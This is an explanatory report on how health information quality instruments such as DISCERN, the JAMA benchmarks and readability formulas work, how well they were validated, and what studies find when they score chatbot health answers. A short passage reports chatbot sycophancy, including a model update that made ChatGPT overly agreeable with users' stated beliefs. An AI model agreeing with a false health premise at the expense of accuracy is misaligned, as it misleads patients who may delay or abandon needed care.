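# Health information quality standards and AI chatbot advice

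## What are health information quality standards, and what is different about a chatbot?

Consumer health information is material about health, illness or treatment written for patients and the public rather than for clinicians. Examples include the leaflet in a box of tablets, a hospital's booklet on hip replacement and a charity's web page on diabetes. Health information quality standards are the criteria and rules that researchers, publishers and governments use to judge such material or decide how closely to supervise it. These standards developed over about thirty years around text that is the same for every reader. Many people now also put their health questions to chatbots, programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that write a new answer to what each person types.

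### Rating content and sorting products

Doctors and health services handed out leaflets long before anyone scored them. Two changes in the 1990s made their quality matter more. Medicine was moving towards the idea that patients should help choose their treatment, and a patient cannot choose sensibly between surgery and drugs from a leaflet that leaves out the risks of one of them. The web also let anyone publish medical advice, and readers could not easily tell a university clinic from a seller of remedies. Nobody could check every page, so researchers wrote checklists for judging individual pages. The best known, DISCERN, dates from 1999 and has 16 questions about written information on treatment choices.

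A checklist of this kind is a quality instrument, a fixed set of questions or criteria that a rater uses to score a piece of health information. The rater reads the finished text and answers questions such as whether it names its sources and whether it describes the risks of each treatment. The score's usefulness depends on its validity (how well it measures what people take it to measure) and on inter-rater reliability (how closely different raters' scores for the same material agree). Inter-rater reliability presupposes a fixed text that more than one rater can score.

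Regulators mostly sort health products into categories and attach duties to each, rather than grading the quality of the information. The most important category here is the medical device, which in law is a product that its maker intends for the diagnosis, treatment or prevention of disease, and which can be software. Whether a product counts as a device therefore depends largely on its intended use, meaning the purpose the maker gives it, as regulators infer it from the maker's claims, the design and the circumstances. The publisher of a family medical encyclopedia does not need a device regulator's permission to sell it, but the maker of a program that reads a heart trace and flags an abnormal rhythm generally does, in the United States from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Sorting products takes less work than grading information because nobody has to read every sentence, but it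 works only as long as a product's purpose stays the same.

### How a chatbot composes an answer

A chatbot uses a language model, a program that its developers have fitted to an enormous quantity of text so that it can estimate how a passage will continue. Given a passage, the model calculates a probability for every word or part of a word that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some element of chance, adds it to the end, and repeats the process with the longer passage. A page of medical advice takes several hundred of these steps. Developers also train the model further so that its output reads as a helpful reply, but it still produces text in the same way.

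A chatbot writes a new answer to a question about sore throats rather than retrieving a finished page. Even when it searches the web first, the software adds the search results to the text the model is given, and the model writes its answer from that.

The passage is the whole conversation so far, including every message the user has typed and every answer the chatbot has given. If someone asks what is causing their sore throat, the most likely continuation is an answer that begins with viruses, since viruses cause most sore throats. If the same person mentioned three messages earlier that a streptococcal infection is going round their daughter's school, an answer about bacteria becomes more probable. A good doctor would often want the answer to change in this way, but a false statement in the conversation can change it just as easily.

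The passage usually includes text the user never sees or has forgotten. The company adds standing instructions at the top, and some products add notes from earlier conversations or entries from the user's medical records. Two people who type the same question may therefore get different advice for reasons neither can see. One person who asks twice may also get different wording, because chance affects the output.

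A chatbot can have a very large number of different conversations about the same health question. If twenty facts about a patient might affect the answer, such as age, pregnancy, kidney disease or another medicine, and the person can mention or omit each one, more than a million conversations are possible, even before differences in phrasing. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA acknowledged that devices built on generative AI (AI that produces text or images) may have a range of inputs and outputs too large to test, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive.

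The model behind a chatbot also changes. According to Reuters' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), a news story about a lawsuit against OpenAI, the company updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, found that the update had made the chatbot overly agreeable, withdrew the update, and retired the model in February 2026. The product was called ChatGPT throughout. A rater can save one answer and score it like a leaflet, but the score is for that answer, which one version of the model gave in one conversation. Someone would have to establish separately how far the score applies to the answers other people get.

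### What the user brings to the answer

A user-supplied premise is something the user states or takes for granted in a question, whether true, false or incomplete, on which the chatbot may build its answer. Once the user types a belief, it becomes part of the text from which the model computes its answer, so it can affect what the answer says. Leaflet readers also hold mistaken beliefs, but these don't change the printed text.

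The premise of a question can be false or incomplete. Someone who asks which antibiotic clears a cold fastest assumes, without saying so, that antibiotics treat colds. They do not, because colds are caused by viruses and antibiotics do nothing against them. Someone who asks for the strongest painkiller on sale without a prescription, but does not mention that they take a blood thinner, has said nothing false. They have still left out a fact that could change the answer, because some common painkillers raise the risk of bleeding in people who take blood thinners.

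A premise can also be true and still mislead. For example, someone might sit beside a friend with covid on Monday evening, test negative on Tuesday morning, and ask whether it is therefore safe to visit a frail grandmother that afternoon. The facts are relevant and correct, but they don't show that the visit is safe, because a test taken so soon after contact can easily miss an infection.

The distinction matters because each kind of premise needs a different response. A chatbot should correct a false premise and ask the user about an incomplete one. A true but misleading premise leaves nothing to correct and perhaps nothing to ask, so a good answer has to explain why the conclusion does not follow. Misleading and incomplete premises are not sharply separated. If the person had left out Monday's meeting, the same negative test would have been an incomplete premise.

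A chatbot's answer does not always follow the user's premise. *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), OpenAI's report on how Americans use ChatGPT, includes the story of Ayrin Santoso, a tax professional in San Francisco whose mother in Indonesia had suddenly lost vision. The family blamed fatigue. Santoso typed in the symptoms, the advice her mother had already received and some context, and the chatbot warned of a hypertensive crisis (dangerously high blood pressure) and a possible stroke. Her mother took a blood pressure reading, which supported the warning, and went to hospital. She has since recovered 95% of the vision in the affected eye. OpenAI chose this anecdote, so it shows that a chatbot can get past a family's wrong explanation but not how often one does. It is also unclear whether Santoso suggested fatigue as the cause or only reported what she knew. This may matter because models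 can agree with a user's stated belief at the expense of accuracy, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

### How many people ask, and with which products

In that same report, from January 2026, OpenAI said that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about healthcare. One in four of its roughly 800 million regular users did so in any given week, and the subject made up over 5% of all messages. OpenAI later gave weekly figures of more than 230 million people in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), also from January, and more than 300 million in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), from July. Many of these people are asking on behalf of somebody else, so a premise passes through one more person before it reaches the chatbot. EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* reports OpenAI's estimate that in October 2026 US users sent over 40 million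 messages a week about another person's healthcare.

These are OpenAI's counts of its own traffic, but outside evidence also suggests that people often ask ChatGPT about health. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that volunteers in the United States had shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the largest of 28 subjects. It was the main topic of 10.2% of conversations, and 49% of participants raised it at least once. The 10.2% share is higher than OpenAI's 5%, but the figures don't really conflict, because Rutgers counted US volunteers' conversations while OpenAI counted single messages worldwide.

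Surveys suggest that about a third of US adults use AI chatbots for health information. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), which reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, found that 34% ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found that 32% had done so in the past year. OpenAI's own survey found that three in five adults had used "AI tools" for health or healthcare within three months, but that term covers more than chatbots, and Pew's figure is the safer guide because its panel is nationally representative. In YouGov polling, only 8% of Americans named AI as the first place they turn for health information, compared with 22% for healthcare professionals and 12% for health websites.

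For the standards, the kinds of questions people ask matter more than the number of people asking. Kikuchi and colleagues found that a quarter of US adults use chatbots to diagnose symptoms and that 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. In both uses, a wrong starting assumption could delay care. Nearly half of the chatbot health users (47%) called the information extremely or very helpful, and only 5% found it unhelpful. These ratings measure satisfaction, and a person may be very satisfied with a chatbot that has agreed with their false premise. Often, no clinician is available to object either. By OpenAI's count, seven in ten health conversations take place outside 8am to 5pm. That share is less striking given that 15 of the day's 24 hours fall outside that period, but it does mean that most of these users could not have called their doctor's office instead.

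Companies have begun building products for this demand. On January 7, 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a separate space inside ChatGPT where a small group of early users could connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health. The company described it as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". In July it began releasing a revised version, Health in ChatGPT, to US adults. Early testers had held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the separate space, so the new version can use connected records anywhere in ChatGPT with the user's permission. Fierce Healthcare's *AI chatbot use for health information up 16% from 2024* mentions a similar Microsoft product, Copilot Health.

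Connected records should help with incomplete premises, since the user no longer has to remember every medicine, but they can also introduce false premises. OpenAI warns that a medicine may remain listed after the person has stopped taking it, and asks users to report such changes. The user has then supplied the false premise only by connecting the record, and may not know it is there.

### A person on blood pressure tablets

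People often ask AI about medicines and their side effects. In a late 2025 survey by West Health, a US health policy organisation, and the pollster Gallup, 58% of people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days had asked about physical symptoms and 46% about medication side effects. In a made-up example that combines the two, a person takes tablets for high blood pressure and has begun to feel dizzy.

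In version A, the person tells a chatbot that they take blood pressure tablets and have been feeling dizzy, and asks what can cause this.

In version B, the person writes that the tablets are making them dizzy, says they are stopping the tablets, and asks which supplements to take instead.

Version C opens with the message from version B and continues for several turns. The person defends the plan against whatever reservations the chatbot expresses. They write that they have felt worse ever since the prescription, that a friend came off the same tablets and is fine, that the doctor never listens, and that the next appointment is five weeks away. Each message ends with the request for supplements.

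The person, the tablets and the dizziness are the same in all three versions, and a printed leaflet about the tablets would be the same too. Such leaflets commonly list dizziness as a possible side effect and advise patients to speak to a doctor or pharmacist before they stop taking the tablets. The person would find that advice in versions A and B, and in version C the wording would be unchanged at the fifth reading, however good their objections. They may disbelieve the leaflet or never read it, and it provides no way to find out whether the dizziness comes on when they stand up. But a rater who has scored the leaflet has scored the same text that all of these readers were given.

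The chatbot generates each answer from the whole conversation so far, which differs between the three versions. In version A, the conversation contains a symptom and an open question. In version B, it contains a cause, a decision and a request that follows from both. By the end of version C, it also contains the chatbot's earlier answers and all the person's objections to them.

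## What do the established instruments measure, and how well were they validated?

DISCERN came out of a British project to set quality thresholds for the treatment information that health services, charities and drug companies gave to patients. The British Library and the National Health Service's research programme paid for it. *The DISCERN Handbook* (Charnock, 1998) explains each question with examples, and the paper *DISCERN* (Charnock, Shepperd and colleagues, 1999) reports the test results.

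### How DISCERN works

The project recruited a panel of hospital doctors, general practitioners, self-help group representatives, a health journalist, a medical publisher and others. The panel started with a random sample of patient information on heart attacks, endometriosis and chronic fatigue syndrome. The evidence about treatment is much firmer for some of these conditions than for others, so criteria that worked for all three might also work for other conditions. The panel drafted questions, tested them on new material about the same conditions and revised them based on the results. Then 15 information providers and 13 members of self-help groups applied the instrument to leaflets from 19 national self-help organisations.

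This procedure is the main argument for DISCERN's content validity, meaning that its questions cover what they should. The testers also filled in an eight-item questionnaire, from which Charnock and colleagues concluded that content validity was good. This evidence is informed opinion, as is usual for content validity, and it holds only for the subject the panel had in mind, which was treatment choices. A leaflet scores little on DISCERN for explaining when chest pain needs an ambulance, and many of the questions people ask chatbots are of that kind.

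In questions 1 to 8 of the instrument, the rater judges reliability by checking whether the text has clear aims, achieves them, is relevant, makes its sources and dates clear, is balanced, points to further help, and mentions uncertainty. In questions 9 to 15, the rater checks whether the text explains how each treatment works, its benefits and risks, what happens without treatment, and how treatment affects quality of life. These questions also cover whether the text makes clear that other options exist and supports a joint decision with a doctor or family. Question 16 is an overall rating.

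Raters answer each question on a scale from 1 to 5. A 5 is a definite yes, a 1 is a definite no, and a score in between means the text partly meets the criterion. For question 16, Charnock advises a 5 if most of the earlier ratings were 4 or above and a 1 if most were 2 or below, but she also calls the answer an "intuitive summary" and encourages raters to trust their own opinion.

Her examples show how little a text needs to score well on some questions. For question 11, on risks, the rater needs to find only one risk for each treatment the text describes. "Side-effects include dizziness, muscle pain and insomnia" earns the full 5, regardless of how common those effects are or whether the writer left out a more dangerous one. For question 10, on benefits, a sentence promising most people a complete cure within a few weeks also earns a 5, and a leaflet could get that score with the same sentence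 even if the remedy were useless.

DISCERN does detect some quackery. One of Charnock's invented examples is a leaflet for a skin treatment whose only evidence is the scientist who sells it and one "miraculous" cure. It scores 1 each for balance, uncertainty and acknowledging other choices. But these low scores reflect its tone and sources, and a calmly written leaflet with references could be just as wrong.

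Charnock writes that raters cannot use DISCERN to assess scientific accuracy, because they would have to check the text against other sources, and she designed the instrument for people working alone without specialist knowledge. In her notes on individual questions, she also warns that a high mark for dates shows only that the text gives dates, not that the information is current, and that a high mark for sources does not show that the sources are good.

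### The total out of 80

Studies that use DISCERN now commonly report a total between 16 and 80, but the handbook contains no such total. *Website Quality Indicators for Consumers* (Griffiths and Christensen, 2005) reports that the original measure of quality was the answer to question 16 alone, and that later researchers began adding up the first 15 answers, for a total between 15 and 75. Others also add the answer to question 16, which gives the range of 16 to 80.

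Whittaker and Sun (2025), in *Quality and readability of chatbot responses to patient questions*, give the usual bands for the 80-point total as very poor up to 27 points, poor from 28, fair from 39, good from 51 and excellent from 63. Researchers apply nearly the same cut-offs to the 75-point total. "Excellent" starts at 63 out of 80 (79%) in *Quality Assessment of Hypertension Treatment–Related Information on WeChat* and at 63 out of 75 (84%) in *Content Quality of YouTube Videos About Pain Management After Cesarean Birth*. *Quality Assessment of Health Information on Social Media* (2025) uses different bands, with "moderate" running from 33 to 64, so a text with 63 points is excellent in one study and moderate in another. Griffiths and Christensen noted in 2005 that the best cut-off points still needed to be determined.

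Adding up the answers also creates a problem when some questions don't apply. Charnock tells raters to skip question 2 if a text has no clear aims, and to leave out irrelevant questions, such as the one about no treatment when the text is a leaflet on childbirth. Totals are not comparable if raters skip different questions. *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions* (2026) avoided this by giving a 1 for any treatment criterion an answer did not address, but a short, correct reply to a narrow question then loses points for omitting information the question didn't ask for.

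A leaflet can also get a high total despite a serious gap. Suppose it scores 1 on each of risks, what happens without treatment, quality of life and uncertainty, and 5 on everything else. Its total is 64, which is "excellent", although a patient reading it would learn nothing about what could go wrong.

### How closely raters agree

Two people who scored leaflets at random would sometimes give the same score, so a simple percentage of agreement flatters them. Researchers therefore often use a statistic called kappa:

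kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means raters agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Charnock and colleagues used a weighted version, which gives partial credit when two scores are close. For the overall rating in question 16, they found a kappa of 0.53 among the expert panel, 0.40 among information providers and 0.23 among self-help group members.

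If two raters sorted 100 leaflets into good and bad, and each called half of them good, they would agree on about 50 by chance. A kappa of 0.53 would mean they agreed on about 77, and a kappa of 0.23 on about 62. The lowest figure came from the group closest to the patients for whom the project built the instrument. It is hard to reconcile with the handbook's statement that users "independently reached very similar conclusions" about overall quality. Charnock and colleagues still called DISCERN reliable, but added that experience improved agreement and that patients would benefit from training.

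Later results follow the same pattern. Kusama, Takahashi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Principles for Health-Related Information*, had six Japanese breast cancer surgeons rate 60 YouTube videos about treatment. Agreement (kappa) on DISCERN's overall rating was 0.45 among all six surgeons, 0.60 among the three with more than ten years of experience, and 0.21 among the three with less, even though all six had attended the same hour of instruction.

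Studies that report totals often give higher figures. Griffiths and Christensen found a correlation of 0.86 between two health professionals' totals, and correlations from 0.68 to 0.78 between three consumers'. Some of the difference is real, since adding up 15 answers evens out disagreements on single questions. But a correlation only measures whether raters put texts in a similar order. If one rater always scored ten points lower than the other, the correlation would still be 1, even though they would regularly put the same text in different bands.

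### Shorter instruments and a certificate that ended

Raters often want something quicker than DISCERN. Singh and colleagues shortened it to five criteria for YouTube: clarity, reliability, balance, additional information and uncertainty. This modified DISCERN drops the whole part on treatment, including benefits and risks. It also goes against the DISCERN handbook, in which Charnock says raters must not use questions or sets of questions separately.

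Researchers also score the short version in different ways. *Is quality of YouTube content on Bankart lesion and its surgical treatment* (2020) gives each criterion 0 to 5 points. *Quality and Reliability Analysis of YouTube Videos Related to Neonatal Sepsis* describes a five-point scale for each item, with scores under 3 counted as poor. In *AI-Enhanced evaluation of YouTube content on post-surgical incontinence following pelvic cancer treatment*, a video gets one point for each criterion it meets. That last paper describes the short version as validated and traces it to the 1999 questionnaire, but the 1999 agreement figures are for people answering all the questions about printed leaflets.

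The Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA) proposed its benchmarks in 1997, before DISCERN, as a minimum standard for medical websites. *Quality, reliability and popularity assessment of Turkish YouTube videos on human papillomavirus* (2026) describes a four-point scale, with one point each for a named author, references, disclosure of sponsorship and conflicts of interest, and dates of posting and updating. A score of three or more counts as high reliability. Anyone can apply the benchmarks in a minute, and they leave little room for disagreement because raters only check whether items such as a date are present.

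The HONcode certified publishers instead of scoring texts. The Health On the Net Foundation, a Swiss body, reviewed websites that applied voluntarily and free of charge, and rechecked them periodically. *Thoracic Surgery Information on the Internet* lists the code's eight principles, which include showing the authors' qualifications, citing sources, protecting visitors' privacy, backing up claims about treatments and naming funders. The foundation later closed the scheme, and Cherian (2023), in *Health On the Net Foundation 'permanently discontinued'*, quotes a notice on its website that gave December 15, 2022 as the end date. One certified publisher, the Australasian Menopause Society, still offers its final certificate for download and states in *HON Affiliation* that it continues to follow the principles, though the foundation no longer checks whether it does.

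The Global Quality Score is a single rating from 1 to 5. A 1 means poor quality and flow, with most information missing, and a 5 means excellent quality and flow, and high usefulness to patients. The rater, usually a clinician or researcher, has to decide what good information on the subject would contain. In principle, this lets an expert mark down a false statement, which the JAMA benchmarks do not allow. But the descriptions of the five levels do not mention accuracy, and two experts may give the same video a 3 for unrelated reasons.

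EQIP (Ensuring Quality Information for Patients) has 20 items on completeness, presentation and usability. In the simplest scoring, the rater answers yes or no to each item, and the score is the percentage of yes answers. Its developers, Moult, Franck and Brady, described their 2004 validation as preliminary.

The Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, is mainly for professionals who choose materials for patients. They agree or disagree with statements about a text, such as that it uses everyday language or breaks an action into steps. Their answers produce one percentage for understandability and another for actionability, meaning how easily readers can tell what to do. The developers tested agreement between raters and tried materials out on consumers. The actionability score doesn't measure whether advice is safe, so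 clear, numbered instructions for coming off blood pressure tablets without seeing a doctor could score very well.

| Instrument | What it scores | Who rates, and how | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISCERN | Reliability and coverage of treatment choices | Patients or professionals; 16 questions, each 1–5 | Expert panel; kappa from 0.23 to 0.53 in the original test; mixed results against accuracy |
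| Modified DISCERN | Clarity, reliability, balance, further information, uncertainty | Mostly researchers; 5 criteria, several scoring schemes | Leans on that of the full instrument |
| JAMA benchmarks | Author, references, disclosure, dates | Anyone; 4 yes/no points | Named author and dates did not track accuracy in one test |
| HONcode (ended 2022) | A publisher's conduct under 8 principles | The foundation's reviewers; certified or not | Logo went with accuracy in one test |
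| Global Quality Score | Overall quality, flow and usefulness | Mostly clinicians or researchers; one rating, 1–5 | Chiefly agreement between raters within single studies |
| EQIP | Completeness, presentation, usability | Mostly professionals; 20 items, as a percentage | Preliminary, by its developers |
| PEMAT | Understandability and actionability | Mostly professionals; two percentages | Rater agreement and consumer testing, by its developers |

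### Readability formulas

Many studies add a readability score, which needs no rater at all. The two usual formulas use only the average length of sentences and the average length of words. Rudolf Flesch published the first in 1948, and Kincaid and colleagues adapted it for the US Navy in 1975:

Flesch Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

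Reading Ease scores normally run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean easier text. Grade Level is expressed as a year of US schooling, so lower is easier. Whittaker and Sun note that the US recommendation for patient material is a sixth-grade level, which they equate with a Reading Ease score of 80 or more. They equate scores between 30 and 50 with college level.

Advice for the person with the blood pressure tablets might read, "Your tablets may make you dizzy. Do not stop them before you talk to your doctor." It has 16 words in 2 sentences (8 per sentence) and 20 syllables (1.25 per word). Its Reading Ease is 206.835 − 8.12 − 105.75, or about 93. Its Grade Level is 3.12 + 14.75 − 15.59, or about 2.3, so a child of eight could probably read it.

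Changing two words gives "Your tablets may make you dizzy. You can stop them before you talk to your doctor." The advice is now the opposite, but the scores are exactly the same because the numbers of sentences, words and syllables have not changed. Neither formula accounts for what the words mean, and shuffling all 16 words while keeping the two full stops in place would not change the scores either.

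The formulas roughly predict how hard a passage is, because their developers fitted them to people's results on reading tests. On short texts, however, a small change in wording can shift the score a lot. Changing "doctor" to "cardiologist" in the first version raises the Grade Level from 2.3 to 4.5, although a heart patient probably knows the word. Whittaker and Sun point out that bullet points and tables also distort the score, because software often can't detect where a sentence ends.

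### Do high scores go with accurate content?

Criterion validity is how well a score matches an independent standard for what it is supposed to measure. If people use these scores to judge accuracy, the natural standard is a clinical guideline or the judgement of clinicians who have checked the content.

The best result for DISCERN comes from Griffiths and Christensen. They scored 24 depression websites against an Oxford treatment guideline, counting how many of 20 points each site got right. Two other professionals and three consumers with a history of depression then rated the sites with DISCERN. The professionals' totals correlated with the guideline scores at 0.80, and the consumers' at 0.62.

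Those are strong correlations for a checklist that involves no fact-checking, but they need careful interpretation. The guideline score counts correct points, so it rewards a site for covering a lot. A site with ten correct points and two dangerous mistakes would outscore a site with three correct points and no mistakes. The average site got fewer than 4 points out of 20, so DISCERN may have been separating detailed sites from nearly empty ones. PageRank, Google's automatic measure of how many pages link to a site and how important those pages are, correlated with the guideline score at 0.59, almost as well as the consumers' ratings. Griffiths and Christensen warned that correlations of about 0.6 would misclassify some sites. They also cited three earlier studies with professional raters. Two found a link between DISCERN and scientific quality, and one found no clear relationship.

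Kusama and colleagues found much less agreement between DISCERN and expert judgement. Their six surgeons also judged whether the main claims in each video were accurate and whether they could do harm. The kappa between a surgeon's DISCERN rating and the same surgeon's expert judgement was only 0.27, and it ranged from 0.01 to 0.51 for individual surgeons. The surgeons did not fully agree with one another about the content either (0.54), which limits how well any instrument could have done. Still, a surgeon's DISCERN rating of a video often differed from that surgeon's own view of whether its claims were right.

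Researchers have also tested the individual signs of quality that these instruments rely on. Fallis and Frické (2002), in *Indicators of accuracy of consumer health information on the Internet*, compared 100 web pages about fever in children with authoritative advice. The more accurate pages were more likely to display the HONcode logo, a copyright notice or an organisation's web address. Pages with a named author, medical credentials or a recent date were no more accurate than pages without them. This is a problem for the JAMA benchmarks, which award half their points for authorship and dates.

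*Commonly cited website quality criteria are not effective* (Bernstam and colleagues, 2008) tested whether 15 common quality criteria could identify inaccurate web pages about breast cancer. Two clinicians read 343 pages and found 41 inaccurate statements on 18 of them. None of the criteria reliably identified those pages, alone or in combination, and the number of criteria a page met explained 1.6% of the variation in whether it contained an error. The page's topic was a far better predictor, since the odds of an error were about 16 times as high on pages that covered complementary and alternative medicine. With only 18 inaccurate pages, the study could have missed a modest effect, but a useful screening test would have to explain much more of the variation.

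I think these studies disagree less than they seem to, because Griffiths and Christensen counted correct statements and Bernstam and colleagues counted false ones. Careful publishers probably write fuller pages and also give their sources, so a checklist can indicate how much good information a page has. But a checklist can miss an isolated false statement on an otherwise careful page, because the error barely changes how the page looks.

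Construct validity is a looser test, used when no agreed standard exists. It checks whether a score correlates with other things that should accompany quality. In *COVID-19 Information on YouTube*, a study of videos in eleven languages spoken across Africa, misleading videos had the lowest average score on a five-point DISCERN, as expected. But *Anaesthesia for total hip and knee replacement* found no significant difference in DISCERN scores between websites with and without HONcode certification, though the sample was small. In Griffiths and Christensen's study, the professionals' DISCERN ratings correlated at 0.95 with their own satisfaction with the sites. This may be because good sites satisfy experts, or because raters form a general impression of a site that both scores mostly reflect.

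### The defence of the instruments

Defenders can reply that the instruments were never designed to do what critics fault them for not doing. DISCERN is meant to assess whether a text helps someone make a choice. A patient deciding about surgery needs to know that there are alternatives, that each has risks, and what happens if they wait. A text can omit all of this and still be accurate, so fact-checking would not reveal the problem. Patients also can't check medical facts themselves, but they can see whether a leaflet gives its sources.

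I find this largely convincing for DISCERN, with one reservation. Charnock's handbook also presents the questions on sources, dates, balance and alternatives as a way to assess "the most common causes of inaccurate or unreliable information". This implies that texts with these faults are more often wrong, and the evidence for that is mixed. Most of these instruments score proxy indicators of quality, such as the disclosure of commercial interests. Burkell, who studied what consumers think a seal of approval certifies, separates these from core aspects of quality, such as accuracy.

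The defence does not cover researchers who report the scores as measures of something else. Some researchers are careful about this. *Cross-platform assessment of short-form video quality on the gut–liver axis* (2025), for example, states that its instruments do not judge scientific correctness. But *Large language models and child mortality* (2026), a study of chatbot answers, describes its use of DISCERN under the heading "Reliability and accuracy".

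### What the instruments take for granted

The instruments share some assumptions that were reasonable in the 1990s, including that the text stays the same. Charnock defines a publication as a written document such as a book, leaflet or magazine article, and advises raters to read all of it before rating it. The HONcode's periodic checks allowed for changes to websites, but only at the pace at which an organisation edits its pages.

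Another assumption is that somebody wrote the text at a particular time. Two of the four JAMA points depend on it. DISCERN's question 4 excludes the author or producer as a source because that information is "nearly always provided" and so would not help distinguish good publications from bad. Question 5 comes with advice on finding the date on the back of a leaflet and telling a revised edition from a reprint.

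The established instruments are designed to rate information for a general reader, or at least a type of reader. DISCERN comes closest to accounting for the individual. Its Question 3 concerns relevance, and Charnock's examples include a pregnant woman with depression whose leaflet on drug treatment never mentions pregnancy. She would rightly give it a 1, while another reader might give the same leaflet a 4.

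Except for the HONcode, which also covered the publisher's conduct, the instruments assume that a rater can judge a text's quality from the text alone. Charnock presents this as an advantage, since a patient can use DISCERN without consulting an adviser or another book. This is a reasonable simplification for a leaflet, because readers get nothing beyond what is on the page.

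## What have studies found by scoring chatbot answers with these instruments?

Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, counted at least 137 studies of chatbot health advice published within a year of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Those that use quality instruments mostly follow the same method. A team of clinicians picks a condition it treats, collects common patient questions, often between 10 and 40, and pastes them into one or more chatbots. Two or three raters then score each answer as though it were a leaflet.

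### Scores up to mid-2025

Whittaker and Sun pooled studies that scored answers to patients' questions with the full DISCERN and also measured readability. They searched in July 2025 and left out studies that did not print their questions in full. That gave them 42 studies and 86 tests, where a test is one chatbot's result in one study.

In 49 of the 86 tests (57%), the average DISCERN score was "good" or better (at least 51 out of 80). Only 10 tests (12%) produced answers below college reading level, and none produced answers at the recommended sixth-grade level. Answers with higher DISCERN scores tended to be harder to read, but the link was weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation.

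Whittaker and Sun also sorted the chatbots into a more capable group, which included every version of GPT-4 and Claude, and a less capable group, which included GPT-3.5 and Copilot. The less capable chatbots averaged 48.9 points in 2023 and 51.6 in 2024, while the more capable ones averaged 54.8 and 56.3. The gap is enough to move the average from "fair" to "good", though the 2023 figure for the more capable group comes from only six tests. These scores are now mostly a historical record, because GPT-3.5 and its close relatives accounted for about a third of the tests and few people would choose them today.

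The readability problem was easy to fix. Whittaker and Sun asked GPT-4o, a newer model than most of the published studies had used, six questions from those studies. Reading Ease rose only from 23 to 28, which is still postgraduate level. When they also asked for sixth-grade wording, the score rose to 75. Only 2 of the 12 simplified answers reached a sixth-grade level, but most reached seventh.

They did not score the simplified answers with DISCERN, so the experiment doesn't show how much content was lost. An earlier study in their collection suggests the loss is small. Adding "in simple terms" to its prompts raised Reading Ease from 39 to 55 and lowered the DISCERN score from 36 to 32. It makes little sense to speak of a chatbot's reading level if one added sentence can change it this much.

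### Newer models

*A Comparative Assessment of Large Language Models in Congenital Hypothyroidism* (Barsal Çetiner and Singin, 2026), one of the more careful recent comparisons, tested four chatbots on a thyroid deficiency that is present from birth and can cause severe intellectual disability if doctors do not treat it early. The researchers took 40 questions from the patient pages of the Cleveland Clinic, the Mayo Clinic and Britain's National Health Service. In December 2025 they put each question to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini and Copilot in a new chat. Two specialists scored the answers with the five-point modified DISCERN and the Global Quality Score. The median was 5 out of 5 on both instruments for every chatbot except Copilot, which got 4 on both. ChatGPT-5.2's answers were the easiest to read, at about an eighth-grade level.

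Near-perfect scores like these are hard to interpret. If the median is 5 out of 5, at least half the answers have full marks, and the instrument can't distinguish good answers from excellent ones. Neither version of ChatGPT gave sources until the researchers asked for them, and they then considered those sources when scoring. A parent who asked only the original question would have received an answer that probably deserved a lower score. Copilot's median score was 4 even though only 60% of its citations were accurate. The questions also came from pages that clinicians had reviewed, so they are unlikely to contain the mistaken beliefs that a frightened parent might have.

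Studies that apply the full DISCERN to models of about the same age report very different totals, on scales that end at 75 or 80. *Quality and Usability of Prostate Cancer Information Generated by Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* gives ChatGPT 5.2 a score of 60. *ChatGPT-5.4 in health education* reports averages from 43.2 to 44.9 across three surgical questions. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* gives ChatGPT 5.5 between 31 and 45 on questions about a wrist injury. Differences in subjects, questions and raters are a much more likely reason for the later releases' lower scores than a decline in ChatGPT itself. If so, readers can't compare chatbots using scores from different papers.

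The chatbots also lose marks for things that have little to do with medical knowledge. *Accuracy, readability, and health information quality of AI chatbot responses*, a study of advice on fasting with chronic kidney disease, breaks the DISCERN scores down by question. ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet got about 4.5 out of 5 for relevance but only about 3 for showing when the information was produced. Readers know the answer was just written, but they also need to know how old the medical knowledge behind it is, which the answer usually doesn't show. Unclear sources were also among the weak points in the prostate cancer study.

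A mediocre total therefore does not mean that an answer is wrong, and some researchers now check accuracy separately. In the wrist study, 8 of 44 answers contained inaccurate or misleading statements, though none met the researchers' definition of potentially harmful advice. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* tested five chatbots with 61 questions and found unsafe or potentially misleading content from all five.

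### Who did the scoring

None of the 42 studies that Whittaker and Sun collected reported training its raters, although DISCERN's developers had found that experience improves agreement. Without training, raters can disagree widely. In an orthodontics study, different raters' scores for the same answers were up to 60 points apart on a scale that spans 64 points, with ratings from "very poor" to "excellent". Some of that gap may reflect differences between groups, because the raters included patients, dental students and orthodontists.

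Scores also seemed to depend on the number of raters. Tests with three or more raters averaged 55.1 points, and tests with one or two averaged 50.8. This difference is nearly as large as the one between the more capable and less capable chatbots. There is no obvious reason why having more raters should raise the average, though it should make it steadier.

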